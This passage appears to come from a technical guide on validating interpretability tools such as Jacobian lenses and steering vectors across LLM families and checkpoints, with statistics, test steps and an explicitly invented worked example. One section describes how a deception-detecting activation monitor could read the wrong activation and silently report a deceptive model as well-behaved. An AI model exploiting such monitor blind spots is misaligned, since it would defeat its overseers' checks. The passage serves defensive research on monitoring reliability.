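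Families also need to be counted separately for each validation level. Armstrong and colleagues used five families but excluded Mistral as a target for refusal, so steering towards refusal passed on at most four. With four passes and no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate across families is 53 percent.

*Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) generalizes this kind of calculation to estimate how many conditions a study must sample for its result to hold on a fresh sample. The number grows with the certainty required and shrinks as the researcher tolerates larger differences. The paper's case study of language models examines, among other things, whether GPT-3 keeps its rank across subtasks and whether the whole ranking stays the same. The calculation assumes that researchers draw the subtasks at random from the benchmark's pool, so its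 estimates don't cover subtasks outside that pool.

Model families are not independent samples, because developers copy one another's designs and train on much of the same public text. Linguists have a similar problem with related languages. *Phylogenetic typology* (2021) explains that the properties of these languages are correlated through common descent, so it models them along a family tree. If ten tested model families came from three lineages whose members always passed or failed together, the ten passes would count as three, and the bound would rise from 26 to 63 percent. For example, testing ten families that all used Llama's rotary pairs would never have exposed the error on ERNIE 4.5.

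Similarity between models can also strengthen a claim. If an untested model copies Llama's design, a tool's success on Llama is much better evidence that the tool will work on that model than the bound suggests.

Developers don't choose families at random either. The extreme case is the family on which the tool was built. The developer kept fixing the code until it worked there, so the pass was certain and should count as n = 0. Choosing further families because they are popular, small or already well supported also makes the bound too optimistic about the rest. Choosing awkward families on purpose makes it too pessimistic, because a pass on Gemma 2, with its capped logits and scaled embeddings, is stronger evidence than a pass on a typical family. The share of families that fail can also overstate the practical risk, since most people may use a few popular families that pass.

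### What has to correspond between two models

Researchers usually want to learn about language models in general but can study only a few. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers have no clear idea of what a representative sample of models would be. The released models are not representative, because particular research and commercial interests determined which ones exist. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) raises the same concern about psychology experiments on language models. A finding in GPT-4 may not hold in Llama or Claude, because their architecture and training can make them work differently despite surface similarities.

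Trott distinguishes five ways in which a mechanism in one model can correspond to a mechanism in another. Different tools need different ones.

| Correspondence | What the two models share | A tool that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A component that does the same job | A steering method that builds a new vector for each model |
| Positional | The layer or relative depth | A hook at a fixed layer |
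| Developmental | The point in training when the component appears | A comparison of training checkpoints |
| Relational | The component's links to other components | A method that traces a path between heads |
| Configurational | The region of weight or activation space | A stored vector reused in another model |

To try this out, Trott studied a simple kind of attention head that looks at the token immediately before the current one. The models were nine random seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. With A(i, j) for the attention from token i to token j, a head's score on a sentence of n tokens is

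R = (A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n−1)) / (n − 1)

These heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. The curves of the highest score over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds at the same model size and 0.95 between sizes. The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 under some seeds and layer 4 under others.

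The correspondence that held up best is one that few tools need. A tool that hooks into layer 3 will miss a head in layer 4, even if that head appeared at the expected point in training. The experiment was also meant to be easy, because the heads are simple and all the models had the same training data. Trott measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output, so even functional correspondence remains unproven here.

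A more abstract description may carry over better to other families. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the algorithm behind a behaviour can stay much the same across training and model sizes while the heads that carry it out change. It also cites a case where the individual features of sparse autoencoders varied between training runs but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. The paper recommends that researchers look for the level of description that stays stable, even if they began with single heads or neurons.

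*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to estimate whether two models share an interpretation without first specifying that interpretation. If the method works on large models, developers could use it to decide which untested families are similar enough to a tested one for its results to apply to them.

The correspondence required also depends on what the tool does, according to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. For classification, they argue, it is enough to know a representation up to an affine map, meaning a matrix plus a shift. The same reasoning applies to two models. If the second model's activation is h′ = Ah + b and A is invertible, then

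w · h = (A⁻ᵀw) · (h′ − b)

A classifier w in the first model therefore has an exact counterpart in the second, but finding it requires knowing A and b. Steering also requires that the directions for one concept be separable from those for others, and editing a single fact requires separating the individual elements.

Joshi and colleagues offer this as a proposal and leave open which correspondence is enough in practice. The proposal fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that probes usually kept more of their performance than steering vectors when transferred.

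### What an overbroad claim can cost

People who believe a tool works on every model family have less reason to check it, and many of the faults produce no warning. An error such as the tuple bug can then lead them to conclude falsely, for instance, that Llama is much harder to steer than another family.

False null results are harder to catch, because researchers may blame the model. Suppose a steering vector has no effect on a new family. Either the tool is faulty there, or the model lacks the mechanism. Suppose also that the researcher initially sees a 20 percent chance that the model lacks the mechanism, that the two problems are independent, and that either would produce the null result.

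Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a model has a certain mechanism. If the researcher trusts a broad claim that the tool works across families, and so puts the chance of a fault in the tool at 5 percent, the probability of a null result is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.24. After a null result, the probability that the model lacks the mechanism is then 0.20/0.24, or 83 percent. If the chance of a fault is really 40 percent, that probability is 0.20/0.52, or 38 percent. A researcher who trusts the tool too much would therefore mistake an ambiguous result for a discovery about the model.

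Errors matter more in safety monitoring. A monitor might measure how far each activation points in a direction associated with deception and raise an alarm above some threshold. If it reads the wrong activation, the scores may stay low, and the log will look like a well-behaved model's. With the tuple bug, the monitor might read only the first conversation in each batch.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that people increasingly propose interpretability methods for safety audits and regulatory compliance, and warns that unstable results can create unjustified confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that even a correct analysis may find one pathway behind a behaviour and miss others. Dumas and the TransformerLens developers described faults in research software, so the harm to monitoring is extrapolated from those cases.

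### The case for claiming broadly

Testing every model family takes a long time. The tutorial chapter *The Jacobian lens* reports that fitting a lens for Qwen3.5-0.8B took about 11 hours on a laptop. At that rate, fitting one small model from each of 59 families would take about 27 days, not including time to test the results. He et al. found that the number of interventions needed to confirm a claim about a circuit grows with the inverse square of the claim's distance from the threshold, so a clear success takes far fewer interventions to confirm than a borderline one. Researchers can also leave untested families out of the claim, which requires no further testing.

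Releasing a tool early lets people with other models and better hardware test it. This has worked well for the Jacobian lens, which outsiders soon tried on Gemma, GPT-2 and Llama. Larson likewise asked for bug reports and planned rapid fixes when announcing TransformerLens 3.0. This is a good reason to release early, but a developer can do so while making only a modest claim about other model families. Users will report a crash, but they can't report a wrong rotary convention if they don't notice it.

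Readers can also expect little from a reference implementation. The README for *jacobian-lens* describes the code as unmaintained and closed to contributions, so the statement that other decoders "adapt cleanly" may mean only that a competent researcher can get the code running on them. This is a fair defence for readers who would run their own checks anyway, but the notice is about maintenance and doesn't identify the decoders Anthropic tried.

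Automation might eventually make claims about untested model families unnecessary. Trott considers the objection that software will soon find the mechanisms in each new model from scratch, and replies that researchers would still need a theory to describe how models differ. But a tool's users don't need such a theory, and if an automatic test on their own checkpoint were good enough, they could rely on its result instead.

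### Three wordings of a claim

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported. One recurring problem was generalizing from a single set of prompts. They attribute the mismatch between wording and evidence to unsettled terminology, not unreliable findings. Their count depends on how they interpreted common verbs such as "encodes".

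Claims about compatibility have the same problem with "works" and "supports". The table compares three possible wordings.

| Wording | What a user can expect | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "Works on most open models" | The code will probably load on a familiar architecture | Which models anyone tested, and what "works" means |
| "Written for decoders with one residual stream; outputs match the original on these 12 checkpoints" | Parity on the 12, and a good chance that the code runs on close relatives | Whether any readout or intervention is meaningful |
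| "On Qwen2.5-7B, the country swap changed answers about France and left Germany's capital unchanged" | A specific effect on that checkpoint with similar prompts | Whether it holds on Gemma, or even on Qwen2.5-1.5B |

Larson's announcement resembles the broadest wording. It lists Mamba among the 48 architectures that TransformerLens supports "out-of-the-box", but later describes the Mamba support as a rough proof of concept. The appendix to Dumas's paper is closer to the middle wording, since it lists the model classes that Dumas tested. *The Jacobian lens* is suitably narrow about how its lens was made, giving the exact checkpoint, the source and number of the prompts, their lack of a chat template, and the target vector of the fit.

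The narrowest wording doesn't help someone with a Llama model decide whether the tool is worth trying. A developer can add a prediction about other families, as long as it is separate from the results and comes with reasons. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, recommend something similar for causal claims. They audited ten papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind such claims. They want researchers to list those assumptions, stress-test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if one failed.

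For the country swap, the developer could write: "We tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. We expect the code to run on other decoders with one residual stream, because it edits only that stream. The swap assumes that the model represents countries in separate directions. If a model doesn't, the swap will also change answers about other countries." Someone using Gemma-2-9b-it would then know to try a question about Germany before trusting the result for France.

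## How to validate a lens or intervention tool on one checkpoint

A claim such as "the country swap leaves Germany's capital unchanged on Qwen2.5-7B" needs evidence from that exact checkpoint. The table gives six steps for collecting it. Their order matters because a fault missed at one step can distort the results of all later steps.

| Step | Test | Pass criterion | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
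| 1. Record | Write down the exact model and settings, and load the model twice | Both loads give the same logits | Mixed-up checkpoints, randomly filled weights | Faults in the tool |
| 2. Parity | Compare logits with the original implementation | Differences no larger than rounding error | Wrong arithmetic | Hooks in the wrong place |
| 3. Location | Write an activation back unchanged, then make a known edit | The write-back changes nothing; the edit reaches every prompt, only where intended | Skipped prompts, edits to padding | A vector that means nothing |
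| 4. Readout | Three numerical checks, then held-out prompts | The checks agree; the lens beats simple baselines | Wrong norm, bad fit, filler words | Whether the model uses the information |
| 5. Intervention | Several strengths, with controls | Some strength changes the target and little else | Effects of any large or related edit | Side effects nobody measured |
| 6. Reproduction | Repeat a published result | A value close to the published one | Faults in prompts and scoring | Errors shared with the original |

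### Recording the checkpoint

A model's name doesn't identify its weights, because a developer can upload new ones under the same name. Hugging Face gives every upload a revision code, and *jspace-lenses* lists the code next to each fitted lens (fee6332c1aba for gemma-4-E4B-it, for example). The validation record should include this code, the versions of PyTorch, Transformers and the tool, the precision, the attention implementation, the tokenizer settings and the chat template.

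Hardware belongs in the record too. According to PyTorch's documentation, 16-bit matrix instructions on AMD's MI200 accelerators turn extremely small numbers into zero, while 32-bit ones keep them. PyTorch also has an optional setting that makes 16-bit attention faster but less precise. So two people can run the same script on the same weights and get slightly different logits.

A fitted lens needs a record of how it was fitted. *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* lists the corpus, the number of prompts (1,000), their maximum length (128 tokens), the nine layers covered, the precision, and the number of positions skipped at the start of each text (16). The number of skipped positions mattered a great deal on GPT-2 small.

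### Parity and the float64 test

The TransformerLens developers publish the differences they usually see between its logits and Hugging Face's. "Eager" attention computes each step separately, while "sdpa" is PyTorch's faster version, which combines the steps.

| Precision and attention | Largest difference expected from rounding |
|---|---|
| float32, eager | 0.00005 (suspicious from 0.0001) |
| float32, sdpa | 0.0005 |
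| bfloat16, eager | 0.01 |

These figures come from one codebase, so a model with unusually large logits could exceed them without having a bug. To check for this, the developers rerun both implementations in float64. Rounding changes a float32 number by up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its size, and a float64 number by up to about 1 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a difference caused by rounding should shrink by roughly eight orders of magnitude, while one caused by a bug will stay about the same.

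The float64 rerun is worth doing even when the float32 result passes. Suppose the tool's final norm adds 10⁻⁵ to the mean square before taking the root, while the original adds 10⁻⁶. If the mean square is 1, the outputs differ by 4.5 parts in a million, so a logit of 10 is off by 0.000045. That error is just within the expected float32 noise, so only the float64 rerun would expose the mistake.

The bfloat16 threshold is awkward to apply. Between 2 and 4, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0156 apart, so if the model returns its logits in that format, a single rounding step exceeds 0.01. Yet a discrepancy as large as the one on GLM-4.7-Flash would still pass. Testers should use float32 whenever the model fits in memory.

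The test prompts should include a single token, a sentence and a long text. Some models, including Gemma 2, have sliding-window layers, where each token can attend only to the most recent tokens. TransformerLens' guide lists the window among the settings that an adapter can fail to pass on, and a prompt must be longer than the window to expose that error.

When parity fails, the guide recommends comparing the two implementations stage by stage, from the embedding through each block to the logits, and looking for the bug at the first stage where they differ. If they differ only after weight processing, the tester can turn on its four operations one at a time: folding the norms, centring the weights that write to the residual stream, centring the unembedding, and folding the value biases.

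### Checking where the tool reads and writes

The simplest test of location reads an activation and writes it back unchanged. If the model's output changes, the hook has probably altered the activation's precision, shape or container type. But the test can't show which activation the hook is reading, because writing back a different one, such as the MLP's output, would also leave the model's output the same. It would also miss the tuple bug, because a hook that reads only the first prompt's activation writes that activation back unchanged.

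A tester can identify which activation a tool uses by comparing it with the hidden states that Hugging Face's library returns on request. Item 0 is the embedding, so the residual stream after block i is item i + 1, counting blocks from 0. Mixing up the two indices shifts every readout by one layer. The last item usually has the final norm already applied, so the tester has to handle it separately.

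The next test is an edit with a known result. The tester puts several prompts of different lengths in one batch and adds αv to one layer's activation at a chosen position t in each prompt. That layer's activations should change by αv at t and stay the same at all other positions. Since a decoder never attends to later tokens, the logits before t must stay the same, and those at t should change. The tester then repeats the edit on each prompt alone. If the logits differ from those in the batched run by more than rounding error, the hook is missing prompts or editing padding.

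Tools that act during text generation need the same test on generated tokens. To save time, most software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and runs only the newest token through the model. A hook that edits "the last position" will then edit every generated token, intended or not.

### Testing the readout

The lens must reproduce the model's own logits at the final layer, as it did in *JLence*, where the difference was zero. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used a looser criterion, that the lens's top token match the model's more than 99 percent of the time. This is too weak for validating code, because a wrong norm can change the probabilities without changing the top token.

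A Jacobian lens must match the logit lens at every layer when a tester replaces J_l with the identity matrix. The variant in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts activations into eight clusters and fits a matrix for each, so the tester would have to replace all eight matrices.

The fitted derivatives must also match finite differences, meaning the measured effect of small steps in opposite directions. For a step of size ε, the error is roughly

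aε² + bu/ε

where u is the rounding error of the number format, and a and b depend on the model. The first term comes from the network's nonlinearity, and the second from the rounding that spoiled small steps on Gemma-2-9b. Testers should try several values of ε and use the range where the result is stable. Judging by *JLence* and *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a reasonable target is agreement within about 2 percent in float32 and one part in a million in float64.

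These checks validate the arithmetic, but a correctly computed lens can still be useless. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied models that run the same layers repeatedly. The obvious counterpart of the usual method is to fit a lens to the state after the last repetition, but this gave poor readouts on both models, so the researchers had to choose different targets.

The same paper checked whether each fit had enough data by tracking how much the average matrix was still changing. On one of the models, the change was at most 1.6 percent by the end. This is a weak test because the thousandth prompt has only a thousandth of the weight, so it can hardly change the average even if results vary widely between prompts. Fitting two lenses on separate halves of the data and comparing their readouts would be more informative.

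The lens should then be tested alongside the logit lens on prompts that weren't used to fit it. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) did this on DeepSeek V3 for additions that the model works out while reading filler dots. It used only the 244 of 1,000 problems that the model solved, since a lens can't be expected to find a number the model never computed. The two lenses performed best at the same layer and position for all three hidden values, and their accuracies differed by at most 2 percentage points. The logit lens found the sum most often at the last layer, but the paper rightly excluded that figure because the last layer is the model's output.

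Picking the best score across all layers and positions will overstate how well any lens works. A tester should choose the layer and position on half the prompts and report the score on the other half.

Another baseline is a fixed list of the vocabulary, ranked by how often each token occurs in ordinary text. The tester scores this list as if it were a lens, and a real lens should do clearly better. The tester can also count how many different tokens the lens ever ranks first, which is how the GPT-2 lens was found to have learned to output commas and spaces. Scoring also requires deciding which tokens count as the right answer. Dumas's library accepts the first token of the word with or without a leading space, which avoids missing "Paris" but can count a fragment such as "Ly" as "Lyon".

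A second decoding method can serve as a cross-check. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into another prompt and has the model put it into words. At middle layers, the two methods agreed on 75.6 percent of 8,864 reasoning steps. In the rest, Patchscopes found the correct answer and the logit lens did not. Patchscopes thus confirmed the answers that the logit lens found but often contradicted it when it found none, so a lens's failure to show an answer is weak evidence that the answer is absent. These results are evidence against the paper's conclusion that an independent method confirms any unfaithful reasoning the logit lens detects.

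### Testing the intervention

Testers have to search for a steering strength that works, because the vector's properties don't reliably predict it. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far a vector separates positive from negative examples and how well it steers. Bhattarai and Alhanai's predictor did much better on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because it also accounts for the spread of the activations.

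Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, gives a good example of how to choose a layer and strength. Raj used one set of data to choose a layer for each behaviour and try eight nonzero strengths at that layer, then tested the best acceptable strength on new data without further changes. The average gain was 0.125 on the data used for the search and 0.124 on the new data. The best layers were 35 to 52 percent of the way through two Llama models and a Mistral, but 63 to 70 percent of the way through Qwen2.5-7B, so a layer chosen on Llama would have been too early for Qwen.

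#### Matched controls

A matched control needs more than one random direction. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), the single random direction shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The learned direction had a far larger effect, but a weaker one could have looked effective or ineffective depending on which random direction the researchers drew. If the learned direction has a larger effect than all B random ones, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so a tester needs at least 19 random directions to reach the 5 percent level.

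Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by different amounts. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) therefore adjusted each vector's strength until it changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, measured by KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). They did this for 960 control vectors on Qwen3-14B, where the steering vector was meant to stop the model from agreeing with users' mistakes.

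At this matched disturbance, random vectors had 26.5 percent of the real vector's effect on average. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any given vector, so beating them is a weak test. Control vectors with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the real one had 73 percent of its effect. The steering vector clearly had an effect, but many quite different directions would have produced most of it.

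A popular alternative is to shuffle the labels, which means rebuilding the vector after randomly swapping the positive and negative text in about half the pairs. The shuffled vector can be too similar to the real one to be a good control. In the extreme case where every pair gives the same difference, the shuffled vector is always a multiple of the real one, and rescaling it to full length makes it identical or exactly opposite. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 to the real vector, and all four that outperformed the real one had cosines above 0.8.

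Averaging the effects of shuffled vectors hides strong steering by individual vectors, because effects in opposite directions cancel. Raj reports that shuffled vectors had an average effect near zero, which could be true even if many of them steered strongly. A validation test should compare the real vector's effect with the whole range of effects from shuffled vectors.

#### Off-target controls

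Random vectors can't show whether an edit affects closely related concepts. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for Kantian ethics and another for utilitarianism, and scored every answer for both. With Y_K(v_U) for the Kantian score under the utilitarian vector, and so on, their measure of specificity is

½ [Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U) + Y_U(v_U) − Y_U(v_K)]

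If both vectors raised both scores by 0.15, each would look successful compared with random vectors, but specificity would be zero. Results on Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B were close to this. Asking for one framework in the prompt separated the scores by 0.75 to 1, but no vector in the main experiment reached 0.083, the smallest difference that Xu and Sun considered useful. At the lower of two strengths, the two vectors produced identical answers in a fifth to more than half of cases. The vectors mostly encoded a request to apply some ethical framework. Vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tone did have distinct effects, so the method can detect a specific effect when there is one.

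Another useful off-target control is to test the intervention in the opposite situation. Luo and colleagues tested their vectors on prompts where the user was wrong and on matching prompts where the user was right, using two models and two scoring methods. In all four combinations, the vectors improved the result when the user was wrong. In three of them, the vectors also made the model less accurate when the user was right, which suggests that they made it more contrary rather than more truthful.

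A control that shows no change also needs enough prompts. If the country swap leaves the answers to all 20 questions about other countries unchanged, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of such answers it would change is still 14 percent. *JLence*'s control used a single question about Germany.

#### Coherence and other losses

A strong edit may produce the target behaviour in text that is otherwise useless. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, accounts for this with a combined score. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes the score as the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, fluency and relevance. An answer rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 1.33. *Steer Like the LLM* also compares methods at a fixed level of coherence, so that no method can gain an advantage by producing less coherent text.

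Raj limited the accuracy loss allowed on three general benchmarks. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 9 of 24 settings held up on new data, compared with 40 of 55 at 3 points. Raj acknowledges that some of the failures at 1 point may come from having too few questions. If steering spoils 3 percent of 1,500 answers and corrects another 3 percent, accuracy doesn't change, but the 95 percent interval reaches down to −1.2 points, so the setting fails the 1-point limit. Even with limits on the three benchmarks, accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell by an average of 10 points, though each test had only 64 questions.

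Results from multiple-choice questions may not hold for free text. In Raj's experiments, vectors meant to increase and to decrease hallucination both slightly increased it in open-ended answers. When Luo and colleagues had people rate free text, steering passed on DeepSeek-V2-Lite and failed on Qwen3-14B. Yet Qwen3-14B had been the only model to pass the right-user and wrong-user test on answer choices. Their automatic judge agreed too poorly with the human ratings to be usable, so testers who use a language model as judge should first check a sample by hand.

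### How the published standards compare

Standards for interventions have developed quickly since 2025. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, add the requirement that an intervention also preserve off-target behaviour when the prompts change. In their tests on excessive refusals and hallucinations, steering mostly preserved fluency, unrelated abilities and related behaviours on ordinary prompts, but it consistently failed to preserve the related behaviours when the prompts changed.

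| Standard | Matched controls | Off-target control | Output quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raj | Random, shuffled and KL-matched vectors | Six other behaviours, without a pass mark | Accuracy on three benchmarks |
| Luo and colleagues | Three kinds, all KL-matched | Users who are right | Human ratings |
| Xu and Sun | Random vectors | Vector for the competing target | Fidelity, coherence, refusals |
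| Goyal and Daumé | Not among the three criteria | Related behaviours, including on shifted prompts | Fluency, unrelated abilities |
| AxBench's score | Not part of the score | Not part of the score | Fluency, relevance |

Xu and Sun's control is the most useful addition to the usual random vectors because it exposed a clear failure that random vectors could not have revealed. It requires a natural competitor, which some steering vectors, such as one for shorter answers, may not have. Luo and colleagues offer the best safeguard against false null results. They recommend that, before concluding a vector has no specific effect, a tester try vectors with a known similarity to the real one to find out what size of effect the procedure can detect. Their six steps don't cover parity or the location of the hook, so a tester has to establish those separately.

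Lenses have no equally developed standard, so a tester needs to combine good checks from several sources. *JLence* concentrates on numerical agreement, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* on a uniform fitting procedure, and *Reading Between the Dots* on comparison with the logit lens. Nadaf used a restricted tuned lens to check whether the logit lens was missing information.

### Reproducing a known result

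The last step is to repeat a published result from start to finish, preferably one with exact numbers for a checkpoint the tester can run. *JLence*, for example, reports agreement rates of 10.7 percent for the Jacobian lens and 2.7 percent for the logit lens at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, close to the 10 and 3 percent that Nikolenko's post had reported for layer 20. The layer numbers may differ only because one source counts from zero and the other from one.

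If no one has published a result for the new checkpoint, the tester can run the same code on a checkpoint that has one. If the code reproduces that result, a later failure on the new checkpoint is easier to interpret, because the general code is less likely to be at fault. Code that only the new architecture uses could still be faulty.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a tester wants to use a Jacobian lens and the France-to-China swap on Example-7B-Instruct, a fictional model. All the results below are invented.

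The tester records revision 3f9c2e1, float32, eager attention, the chat template and a tokenizer that pads on the right. Two loads give identical logits.

The largest difference from the original logits on a nine-token sentence is 0.00008, which is above the usual noise but below the suspicious level. In float64 it falls to 2 × 10⁻¹³, so the difference came from rounding. The long prompt also passes.

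Suppose a tester writes an activation back unmodified and the model's output stays the same. The tester then edits the activation at the last position of eight prompts, but only three predictions change. The other five prompts are shorter, so the edit landed on their padding. After the tester changes the hook to find each prompt's last real token, the edit changes all eight predictions.

The final-layer and identity checks give differences of zero, and the derivatives match finite differences to within 1.3 percent. On 100 held-out questions that require an intermediate step, the Jacobian lens ranks the intermediate concept in its top ten on 46, compared with 21 for the logit lens and 3 for the token-frequency list. The Jacobian lens alone succeeds on 31 questions and the logit lens alone on 6, so the Jacobian lens leads by 25 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 14 to 36.

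For the swap, the tester decides in advance that at least one strength must change at least 60 percent of the answers about France's capital to "Beijing", outperform all 20 random edits, and lower the scores for Germany's capital and for coherence by no more than 5 points each. Each figure comes from 50 prompts.

| Strength | France: "Beijing" | Best random edit: "Beijing" | Germany: "Berlin" | Coherent answers |
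|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0% | – | 96% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 12% | 0% | 94% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0% | 70% | 98% |
| 1 | 88% | 2% | 22% | 96% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% | 8% | 60% |

At a strength of 1, the swap meets every criterion except the one for Germany. At 0.25, it meets the Germany criterion but barely works. The tester finds that c_F − c_C, which sets the size of the edit, averages 4.1 on prompts about France and 3.3 on prompts about Germany. The edit is therefore about 80 percent as large on Germany prompts as on France prompts, although it is meant to affect only France.

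Finally, the tester runs the same code on Qwen2.5-7B and gets a probability of 0.006 for "Beijing" as Germany's capital, close to the 0.005 that *JLence* reports. The code is probably sound, and the swap is not specific to France on Example-7B-Instruct. A tester who stopped after parity or the random controls would have called the tool validated.

### Reporting the result

A table with one row per checkpoint and one column per validation level shows what has and hasn't been tested. The rows below continue the invented example.

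| Checkpoint | Runs | Parity | Location | Readout | Specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example-7B-Instruct, float32 | Pass | Pass | Pass, 8 of 8 prompts | Pass, 46% against 21% | **Fail**, "Berlin" fell from 96% to 22% |
| Example-7B-Instruct, 4-bit | Pass | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Example-7B, base model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not tested | Not tested |
| Example-70B-Instruct | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

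Writing "not tested" in a cell that would otherwise be empty keeps readers from mistaking it for a pass. The developer should link each row to its record from step 1 and give each lens or intervention its own column, because a failed country swap isn't evidence that a refusal vector fails.

### A minimum set for limited compute

Most of these tests are quick. On a MacBook with 64 gigabytes of memory, *JLence*'s numerical checks take seconds and the country swap takes a few minutes, including the Germany control. Even with little data, computing the lens's full matrices takes about 90 seconds for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 20 minutes for a 9-billion-parameter one.

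A tester with one afternoon could do the following:

- Record the settings and compare the logits on a short and a long prompt. Saving the original model's logits to disk first avoids holding two copies in memory.
- Make one known edit to a batch of prompts with different lengths.
- Check the lens at the final layer, then compare it with the logit lens on 20 held-out prompts.
- Try the intervention at three strengths on 20 target prompts and 20 closely related off-target prompts, with 19 random vectors at the chosen strength.

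The intervention test needs 160 short runs with and without the edit, plus 380 for the random vectors. If that is too many, the tester should cut the random vectors before cutting any off-target prompts, and report the matched control as "not tested". On Gemma, a single off-target question exposed the problem.

### When to test again

A pass applies to the recorded settings. The table lists the steps to repeat after a change.

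| Change | Steps to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, including fine-tuning | All, with fitted lenses and vectors rebuilt or tested as they are |
| Quantization | All, using the quantized model as the reference for parity |
| New version of Transformers, PyTorch or the tool | 1, 2, 3 and 6 |
| Different attention implementation, precision or hardware | 1, 2, 3 and a sample of 4 and 5 |
| New tokenizer settings or chat template | 1, 3, 4 and 5 |
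| Different layer, position or strength | 3 and 5 |
| New kind of prompt or language | 4 and 5 |

Quantization warrants a full retest because rounding the weights changes the model. The tool should match the quantized model's output rather than the original model's, and only new readout and intervention tests can show whether the old findings still hold. *Reading Between the Dots* ran its main experiments on 4-bit models and found the same pattern of logit-lens readings in a separate check of that choice.
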